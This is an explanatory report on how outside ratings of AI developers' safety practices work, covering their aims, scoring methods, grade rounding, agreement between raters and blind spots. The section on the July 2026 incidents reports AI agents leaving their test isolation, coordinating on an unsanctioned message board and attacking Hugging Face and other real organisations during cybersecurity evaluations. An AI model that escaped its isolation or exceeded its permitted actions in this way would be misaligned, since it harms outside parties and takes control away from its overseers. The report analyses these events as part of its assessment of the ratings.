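# How public ratings of AI developers' safety practices are meant to work

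## What the ratings are and what their makers want them to change

A public rating of an AI developer is a score, grade or rank that an outside body publishes on how the company handles the risks of its AI systems. Some raters call it a scorecard or an index. The developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build large general-purpose models. The risks include existing harms, such as misinformation, and catastrophes that have not happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, or the loss of human control over a very capable system.

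Nonprofit organisations, university researchers and, in one case, an individual who runs a website rate AI developers' safety practices. They have no power to inspect the companies, so they use published documents and, in some projects, questionnaires that a company may choose not to answer. They check this material against a list of indicators, each covering one practice or disclosure, such as whether the company has published its whistleblowing policy, and turn the results into a score.

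Four projects have publicly rated AI developers more than once since 2023. The earliest is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and partners at other universities. It scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that other people build products on (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, opened a website called AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to track what companies do about extreme risks, and by 2025 the site was scoring seven of them (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

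SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. As Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported, they concern risk management: how a company models threats, looks for flaws in its systems and reduces the dangers it finds. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US think tank on AI safety, followed in November 2024 with the broadest of the four. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has six domains, or groups of indicators with a grade of their own: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.)

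| Project | Who runs it | First edition | Latest edition | Companies in the latest edition | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024, six companies | July 2026, the fourth | Nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Letter grades from A to F, overall and for six domains |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024, six companies | July 2025; study of safety frameworks, December 2025 | Twelve in the December study | 0 to 5 in 2024; percentages in July 2025 |
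| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM, with researchers at other universities | 2023, ten companies | December 2025, the third | Thirteen: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | Points out of 100 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | May 2025; no upkeep since September 2025 | Seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | Percentages by category |

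SaferAI has changed its rating method. For the July 2025 edition, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scored safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a principle the framework does not mention to 100% for exemplary implementation. In December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks, again on 65 criteria. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian report from October 2026, still treats the 2025 edition of the FMTI as current.

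Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer product with a similar name, the "Safety Index", on 1 December 2026. It rates models rather than companies, based on how reliably the models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could rank first with no whistleblowing policy and no plan for a dangerous model, both of which the four projects above try to grade.

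### Why a grade needs a theory of change

A theory of change is the series of causal steps by which the people behind a project expect it to achieve its goal. The phrase comes from the planning and evaluation of social programmes. For example, a charity that opens a free vaccination clinic expects parents to hear of it and bring their children, who should then fall ill less often. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work, as when a clinic is excellent but nobody comes. Writing the steps down shows where to look for the problem if illness does not fall.

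Raters particularly need a theory of change because they can't force anyone to act on a grade. A regulator that fails a product may be able to keep it off the market, but the failing grades FLI gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in July 2026 put the companies under no obligation. Mistral, which placed last, had not answered the institute's survey. When asked for comment, it said the report's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV. For the F to change anything at Mistral, somebody outside the company has to act on it, or somebody inside has to disagree with that reply. Raters have to explain in their theory of change who that would be and what they could do.

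### The exchange under AI Lab Watch's launch post

One rater, Stein-Perlman (2024), discussed the question with unusual candour in the comments under his announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. In the announcement, posted on 30 April 2024, he explained that he had collected actions developers could take to improve safety and had evaluated some companies on them. The project had no funding, legal form or affiliation, and he asked readers to help him find an institution to host it.

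The next day a reader, yanni kyriacos, suggested two versions: the detailed one with its percentages, and a "meme-able" one that would link to it. Stein-Perlman agreed that this would help, but thought a version built for attention would differ in more than simplicity. Its criteria would be better justified, more widely agreeable and less focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). A credible organisation would produce it, or at least endorse and promote it. Experts whom outsiders could recognise as such would do the scoring, ideally by a specific process. He called all this costly and expected someone else to make such a version soon. When kyriacos pressed him, he added that the existing site would still get little public attention even if it got a thousand times more.

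On 2 May another reader, ixex, asked what the site's theory of change was, and whether it was meant to put pressure on the labs, which would presumably take some public attention, or more to help people in AI safety keep track of them. Stein-Perlman answered that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that some weeks earlier he had realised he was not on track to get it. He had launched without a sharp goal, largely to learn from the feedback whether to continue and what the goals should be. ixex thought attention would increase the project's impact a lot and was probably achievable if the project had an institutional home.

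Stein-Perlman's forecast about the niche came true within seven months. The AI Safety Index has an established organisation behind it, a panel of seven academics and governance specialists (among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI), a written procedure, and a letter grade short enough for a headline. It also grades current harms, which concern many readers who find talk of extinction far-fetched, though it keeps existential safety as a separate domain. FLI may not have read the list, since anyone who wants newspapers to print a grade and readers to believe it has to meet much the same requirements.

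AI Lab Watch moved towards the other purpose that ixex had named. When Stein-Perlman introduced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (May 2025), he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. A reader asked why the page then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no great way to play them down while preserving their value. One of the site's designers defended the figures as a practical way to sort a huge amount of prose into categories and show visitors where the interesting differences lie. A percentage can do that for a specialist who clicks through to the evidence, even if it isn't a trustworthy measure of anything. It is much less useful to a newspaper reader who sees only the percentage.

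### What the other makers have written about their aims

When the FMTI's founders launched the index in 2023, they said they wanted to improve transparency as well as describe it, and they explained how an assessment might do so. Their written account is the fullest of the four.

The index's makers hoped that scoring many developers at once would lead each to raise its score over time. They named the practices on which nearly everyone was opaque, or on which one company lagged behind its peers, as prime targets for public pressure. Inside the companies, they expected a small group of employees to matter most: the teams for responsible AI, ethics and safety. They believed that some developers were silent on some subjects because they had never considered whether to speak, rather than because of a conflict over profit, privacy or safety. A safety team at such a company could take the index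 to its managers as a list of possible disclosures, with reasons for them, even if no newspaper reported the score. This implies that companies that are silent through inattention should fill the easy gaps soon after they see the list, but that the list gives companies no new reason to publish what they withhold for commercial or legal reasons.

The founders also intended the index for governments. They expected policymakers to use the indicators to choose what to require, define the requirement precisely, and decide where enforcement was most worth the effort. Their example was the EU's AI Act, then still in draft. The index covered the labour that goes into training data and the effects of models after release, which the founders thought the European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not adequately address. They also suggested that lawmakers might find the draft duty to summarise copyrighted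 training data too vague and adopt the index's more precise definition. A legislator who used the index this way would find the indicators far more useful than the ranking. The aim stated on the project's current website is to measure transparency in order "to bring about greater transparency".

SaferAI wants a more specific reform. When it introduced its ratings, it complained that developers' safety frameworks made no explicit reference to the risk management that other industries had refined over decades. It wants a company to start by stating its risk tolerance as a number, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The company would then use that number to set capability thresholds and the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches each one. In SaferAI's view, a developer that sets a threshold has already chosen a risk tolerance, knowingly or not, and has hidden that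 choice from anyone who might object. No company published such a number at the time, and companies fell furthest short on this criterion. A developer that wanted a high score would therefore have to adopt SaferAI's idea of good practice.

SaferAI hoped that the score would "incentivize AI companies to improve their risk management practices", and promised to make the ratings usable by policymakers, investors and firms that deploy other companies' models. It also named the accountability of private actors as an objective on its ratings site, which beSpacific quoted in *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings might put pressure on companies and were meant to serve as a stopgap until governments made such assessments themselves. SaferAI had designed its grading to be compatible with the EU AI Act and with the G7's Hiroshima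 Process, an international effort to set AI standards. This compatibility would make it easier for officials to take over the work.

The Future of Life Institute has published less of a theory, so readers have to infer its aims from scattered remarks and the design of its index. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes itself only as an independent assessment of companies' efforts to manage immediate harms and catastrophic risks. When the second edition came out in 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he wanted it to be very easy for people to see which companies do what they claim to do. The website lists the press coverage of every past edition, which fits that purpose.

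But the index page also has a section advising each company on how to improve its future score "with relatively modest effort". The survey serves a third purpose, informing the public, which it can do even if every company ignores its grade. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release from the institute, counted it as a win for transparency that five leading companies had taken part for the first time, giving the public new information.

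### The chain, and where the routes part

Put together, these accounts describe one chain with several possible middles:

**evidence → grade → an audience that believes it → leverage over the company → changed practice → less risk**

The projects share the left-hand end. They differ over the audience, and the audience determines the leverage.

For a grade to change a developer's behaviour through public pressure, people have to see it and act on it. Most people who see it will find a letter grade in a news story and never read the methodology, so if they trust it, it will be because of the rater's name and the experts behind it. They can then put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy from it, invest in it or work for it.

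Direct dealings with company staff need far less publicity. A few dozen readers in the right teams may be enough. These readers know their employer's practices better than the rater does, and they will notice a poorly designed indicator at once. Their influence comes from their standing in the company, and it is greater on some matters than on others. A safety team can probably get a missing policy published. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is hard to see how a safety team could do that, since the leadership would have to agree.

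The grade matters least to researchers, because they can read the evidence themselves. They also have no leverage over developers, so a record of what companies do lowers risk only when someone takes a finding from it to an employee, a journalist or a legislator. A reader of AI Lab Watch's launch post similarly hoped that it would help safety-minded people decide where to apply their own social pressure.

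Only lawmakers can force developers to change, and the FMTI's founders gave a reason why this might work where public comparison does not. A developer that discloses much more than its rivals may be at a disadvantage with investors or regulators, and a rule that binds all developers removes most of that disadvantage. But legislation takes time, and Campos offered his ratings in 2024 as a stopgap until governments stepped in. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) presented FLI's latest findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

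All the routes are meant to lead to changed practice, but a developer's score can improve without its practice improving. The FMTI awards points for disclosure, and its founders gave a hypothetical example: a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays twenty dollars but doesn't disclose it earns nothing. Safety frameworks pose a similar problem. In its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fuller frameworks but had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a danger threshold.

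For changes in practice to reduce risk, the indicators must cover the practices that matter, and there is little public information about some of those. In 2024, a commenter objected that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but had found no good way to score it, because a company's security is hard to measure with objective criteria and public information.

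## How a grade is made and when it deserves belief

The four projects rate many of the same companies using much the same public documents, but their scoring methods differ widely in who judges, how finely they divide the question, and whether a company can respond before publication. A reader who knows these differences in method can tell which gaps between scores are meaningful and which could easily have been reversed.

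### Four methods and a rubric

The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade the companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, one on safety incidents and one on military use. By its own account, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April and collected public material until 3 June. That day it sent the seven reviewers grading sheets with the evidence for each indicator. The reviewers graded the domains in their own fields, giving each company one letter grade per domain instead of scoring each indicator, and decided how much weight each indicator should have. The institute averaged these grades into domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores into a total.

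An expert reviewer can recognize when a long chapter of a safety framework commits the company to nothing, even if the chapter might earn points on a checklist. But expert grades are hard to reproduce, because two reviewers may agree on every fact about a company's governance and still grade it differently if one cares most about legal structure and the other about protection for whistleblowers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed, but they could give the published grading sheets to a second panel and compare the results.

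An indicator's weight in the total can also depend on how many others are in its domain, which few readers of the letter grade will notice. All six domains count equally, but Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the total and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60.

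SaferAI breaks the question into much smaller pieces and has its own staff answer them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, sort their 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion has a checklist. For example, under the criterion that a company defines its risk tolerance at least in words, the company should set a tolerance for each area of risk, perhaps as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a biological weapon, and may describe a scenario instead of giving a number. Staff score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and SaferAI has published a definition of each step. One researcher drafted the governance scores and another drafted the rest. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent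 across all twelve companies.

Anyone can check SaferAI's work, because it published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that disputes a score can find the sentence it rests on. The drawback is a narrower view, since the criteria come from a single account of good risk management, by Campos and colleagues, and the researchers read only the safety frameworks. The percentages are also easy to misread as exam marks. SaferAI set an aspirational standard taken from aviation, nuclear power and other mature industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, and a company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 51%.

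SaferAI acknowledges that its grading still involves judgement. The line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp, and moving one criterion of average weight across it changes the total by 25/65, or about 0.4 percentage points. Meta has 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, so three such decisions could close the gap between them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, which came third with 24%. A framework written with the grader's help may be better, but it will also tend to use the grader's vocabulary.

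The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures something simpler, whether a company has disclosed a given fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 100 indicators a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. For the first edition, in 2023, the team collected public information, scored it, and sent the scores to the companies for rebuttal before publishing. Since 2024 the team has asked companies to submit their own reports, and seven of the thirteen did so in 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the information itself, with AI agents helping to search and people reviewing the results.

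Letting companies rebut their scores corrects a common error, because their staff can point to documents that the raters missed. Questions about disclosure also depend less on the rater's judgment than questions about safety, so the scores are easier to reproduce. But the procedure favours companies that take part. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and attributed much of this to effort. Their index therefore measures willingness to take part as well as openness to the public.

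AI Lab Watch's procedure needed the fewest resources because Stein-Perlman judged alone. A single judge applies the same severity to every company, which a changing panel can't guarantee, and he knows why he gave each number. But his blind spots affect every score, and no other judge offsets them. One category covers planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that making them safe is difficult. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% for it, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and the other four companies 0%. A reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called it silly to base a score on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI's published scale answers that kind of question.

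The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed another way to grade safety frameworks in 2024. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and external scrutiny, each graded from A to F. They did not grade any companies, but suggested that others apply the rubric through surveys, audits or a Delphi study, in which experts grade anonymously, see one another's reasons and then grade again. The Future of Life Institute's published procedure has no second round. Adding one would help show whether reviewers disagree because some overlooked a document or because they hold different views of what a company should do.

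Stelling and colleagues object that a word like "robustness" does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. A panel could test this by grading the same twelve frameworks with GovAI's seven criteria. If the two rankings were similar, a rater could use the seven criteria and avoid most of the 780 decisions that the 65 criteria require.

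### How OpenAI lost its C+

The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. It does not explain how it converts a score between two of these values to a letter, but the results suggest that it rounds down. Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of a B- (2.7), and received a C+ (2.3). OpenAI received a C with a score of 2.28, just short of a C+. All 17 overall grades in the July 2026 and December 2025 editions fit this rule.

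The domain grades are also consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's six letters in July 2026 are worth 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, which average 2.10. Its published total is 2.28, so the unrounded domain scores must on average have been higher than the letters' values. The published total is higher than the average of the letters for all nine companies, which would be unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest letter.

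The table compares the two editions and adds the letter each company would have received in July under ordinary rounding. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Published letter, July 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C | C+ |
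| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | n/a | F | F |

Under ordinary rounding, six of the nine companies would get a higher letter, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is legitimate, since many exams treat a grade boundary as a minimum. But the institute does not explain this convention, and one of the edition's headline findings, that three companies from three continents failed, depends on it.

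It also produced OpenAI's downgrade. The institute lowered the company's grade from C+ to C, marking it with a downward arrow, after its total fell by 0.03 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Google DeepMind's total fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C. The institute also reported OpenAI's grade inconsistently. Its tables give the company a C, while the text of the results chapter gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28. Axios reported the grade as a C.

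A little algebra shows how few decisions separate the two letters. Suppose that *n* reviewers graded a domain and that one of them had marked OpenAI one step higher, by 0.3. The domain score would rise by 0.3/*n*. Since the domain makes up a sixth of the total, the total would rise by

**0.3 / (6 × *n*)**

If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer's change from a C to a C+ would add 0.007 to OpenAI's overall score, and three such changes would raise it to 2.30, a C+. But not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute has not said how many graded each. If four did, each change would add 0.0125, and two would be enough. The changes could come from different reviewers in different domains, each of whom hesitated between the two grades.

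The panel also changed between the two editions. The Future of Life Institute lists eight people on the December panel. By July, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer listed, and Robert Trager had joined. If seven people graded every domain, and one of them marked OpenAI a step lower throughout than a predecessor would have, the total would fall by 0.3/7, or about 0.04, which is more than the whole reported decline. The evidence therefore gives no reason to think that OpenAI's practices as a whole got worse, although they may have changed in particular domains.

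xAI's fall of 0.52 is harder to put down to chance. It would take nearly two steps from every reviewer in every domain, or larger drops in a few domains. The scale exaggerates such falls a little near the bottom, because a company that slips from a D- to an F in one reviewer's eyes loses 0.7 at once. Even so, an outsider can be fairly confident that the panel thought worse of xAI in July. The same goes for the large gaps within an edition. No plausible change of one or two reviewers would put Mistral ahead of Anthropic, whereas Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.01 apart, are effectively tied.

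### Whether different raters agree

A grade may be stable and still measure the wrong thing. One check is whether another rater, working separately, ranks the same companies in the same order. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both published scores in December 2025, and five companies are in both sets.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
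|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 16% | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement in one number, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for opposite orders. The squared differences add up to 6, so for five companies it is

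**1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7**

A correlation of 0.7 is less impressive with only five companies. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those agree with the institute's order at least this well, so two raters who ranked the companies at random would reach at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators that SaferAI developed. In July 2026 it also used evidence supplied by SaferAI's team, though the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. The institute takes part of its evidence on existential safety from AI Lab Watch's list of published research. This sharing saves work and probably improves the evidence, but readers shouldn't count similar conclusions from several raters as independent opinions.

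The institute and SaferAI agree slightly less on safety frameworks than on their total scores, even though they use the same indicators in this domain. Ranking the five companies on this domain alone, with ties where the letters are equal, gives a correlation of about 0.6. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, a full grade point lower, while SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind.

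Stelling and colleagues attribute their different ranking to what they chose to measure. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to model how a risk might turn into harm and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also give credit for research and system cards, where Google DeepMind does better, so on this view the assessments complement each other. This explains the difference in total scores well, but it works less well for the Safety Frameworks domain, where the institute's panel also set out to judge the frameworks. At least part of the difference there must come from how people read the same text.

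Raters of corporate sustainability have the same problem on a larger scale. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters in *Aggregate Confusion*. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same attribute with different indicators, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, meaning which attributes an agency considers, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights for 6%.

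The 0.7 for the AI raters is near the top of that range, but it is based on only five companies and shared indicators, which is too little evidence to say that they agree better. The breakdown is more useful because it suggests that raters who want to resolve their differences should argue less about how much each domain should count and more about how much credit a given sentence in a framework deserves. Raters can do that with SaferAI's published reasons but mostly can't with the Future of Life Institute's averaged letter grades, although the institute's reports quote some of the reviewers' comments.

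Agreement on how companies rank also doesn't show how high each should score. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, scored companies' safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI, which assessed different documents against a different standard, gave them 34% and 18%. Both raters put Anthropic well ahead, but a newspaper could have called the company nearly exemplary based on one score and failing based on the other.

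### What a rater cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on companies' own disclosures makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In July 2026 it made its survey more specific by asking about financial, governance and commercial ties between a company and its outside testers, but it can't verify those answers either.

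Security is the most serious gap. An intruder who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can bypass every safeguard the company has built around it. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting the weights, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. A company could assess those risks very well and still leave its own servers poorly defended.

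SaferAI's approach has a different weakness because it rates frameworks, which consist of promises that a company may not keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. A company can also earn a good score for defining a danger threshold that is set too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find fault. As a result, the ratings are too low for companies with good habits and brief documents, and too high for those with impressive documents and poor follow-through.

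Some indicators in the AI Safety Index are only loosely related to how a company handles risk. One gives credit for completing the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company might decline to sign because it opposes the policy but still run a careful testing programme. Both are among the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so they probably have little effect on the total.

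Companies in different countries are also hard to compare, because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies face binding rules and draft standards that shape their behaviour before they take effect. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but it still concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative. Z.ai's D- is thus weak evidence of how the company would behave under other laws.

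The reviewers' own views can also affect the grades. Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Averaging seven opinions cancels out individual quirks but not a leaning that most reviewers share. Such a leaning would probably lower all the grades in Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies received an F in July 2026. It would affect the companies' ranking less, unless the reviewers also favored companies whose leaders talk about the danger as they do.

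### The incidents of July 2026

A grade that tracks real safety should have some relation to what goes wrong later. The July 2026 index got an unplanned test when serious incidents at its two highest-ranked companies became known within weeks of its publication.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations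 during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The index included a warning about roughly the right problem. The Future of Life Institute criticised the whole industry for examining too little of what can go wrong while a model is still inside the company. It noted that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and advised the company to assess these risks before such use. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain that covers internal monitoring and control. Anyone who believed those grades would not have expected either company to have full control of its agents.

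But the warning concerned models that employees use in their work, while these incidents arose during the tests themselves. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company can keep a test of hacking skills inside its test environment. The index may even reward the conduct that creates the danger, since it gives credit for strong elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. That is good practice in a secure environment, but a more thorough test can do more damage if the environment isn't secure.

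The ranking did not predict the incidents, which happened at the two highest-ranked companies. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI came second and led in Risk Assessment. This isn't strong evidence against the index, because the leading companies have more capable models and test them harder, and they or their victims disclosed what had happened. DeepSeek or xAI might have had a similar breach and failed to notice it or chosen not to report it. Nobody can calculate whether higher grades go with fewer incidents, because that would require comparable incident reports from all nine companies and some measure of how many agents each one runs and in what conditions.

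Anthropic's case shows how grades based on public evidence can miss incidents a company has not yet disclosed. Its faulty evaluations began in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The index had a new indicator for major safety incidents, but it covers only publicly reported ones, and Anthropic did not disclose its incidents until eight weeks after the deadline. The reviewers therefore did not know about them when they gave the company a B- for Current Harms, the best grade in that domain.

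### Mistral's objection to the index

Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run or alter them. In Mistral's view, businesses that use the models can then build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on this concentration of power.

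The complaint has some merit. One indicator in Current Harms covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse or screen fine-tuning requests, but it loses that control once it releases the weights. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights. Companies known for open-weight models took four of the five lowest places in July 2026.

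Still, openness can't explain much of Mistral's F. The company failed five of the six domains and got a D- in the other, Information Sharing. Even if the reviewers had given it an A for Current Harms, its total would have risen by at most 4.0/6, from 0.33 to about 1.0, which is a D and still behind Meta. Mistral also promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues recorded that it had not done so.

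The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful cross-check because openness is, if anything, an advantage there. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models tend to disclose more than developers of closed ones. But they still placed Mistral, along with Midjourney and xAI, in the bottom group, which averaged 15 points out of 100. So outsiders can examine Mistral's models but learn little about how the company builds and manages them.

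The closest the index has to an answer is the institute's advice that Mistral publish a safety framework and a governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Mistral could do all of this without closing its models.

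## Pressure from the press, customers, investors and employees

Public pressure reaches a developer in steps. A journalist reports the grade, and someone with leverage over the company notices the report and believes it. Managers then expect to lose customers, capital, staff or goodwill, and conclude that changing the company's practices would hurt it less than those losses. Any step can fail. A grade may reach ten million readers who have no leverage over the developer, or it may worry a large customer about a practice that would cost more to change than the customer's business is worth.

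### When a better grade is worth the cost

An inequality describes the managers' decision. A company adopts a practice when

**G > C**

G is the expected gain in reputation, expressed in money, and C is the full cost of the practice, including any sales the company gives up. The gain is roughly

**G = p × V**

V is the value of the business, investment or labour that the company could lose over its reputation, and p is how much the practice raises the chance of keeping that value. If few people see or believe the grade, or if the practice barely changes it, p is close to zero.

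In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer is considering whether to publish its whistleblowing policy and whether to delay its next model by two months to finish testing. The rating it cares about has six equally weighted domains of four indicators each, so each indicator makes up 1/24 of the overall score. Either change would raise one indicator from an F to a B, a gain of 3.0 points, which would raise the overall score by 3.0/24, or 0.125. The managers think this increase would make them two percentage points more likely to keep business worth $100 million, so the expected gain from either change is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million.

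Preparing the policy for publication costs $300,000 in lawyers' time, less than the $2 million gain in reputation, so the company publishes it. Delaying the model would cost $400 million in sales, 200 times the gain, so the company releases it on schedule. If wider press coverage doubled the gain to $4 million, the company would still make the same two decisions, but it might now pay for a $3 million outside audit it had turned down.

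The inequality implies that companies will change inexpensive disclosures first, and that extra publicity will mostly affect practices whose benefits to the company already nearly covered their costs. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, gave an example of improvement that fits this when he told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Google had become more transparent about its whistleblower policy.

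In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute lists improvements that it says need only "relatively modest effort", but they demand very different amounts from companies. The institute advises Alibaba Cloud to publicise a whistleblower policy, which might occupy a few lawyers for a month. It also advises Anthropic to restore its pause commitments, which could one day oblige the company to stop work on its main product. Publishing a policy is also the easier part of protecting whistleblowers. The institute found Meta's policy reasonable as written but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. To change that, Meta would have to give up some control over its critics.

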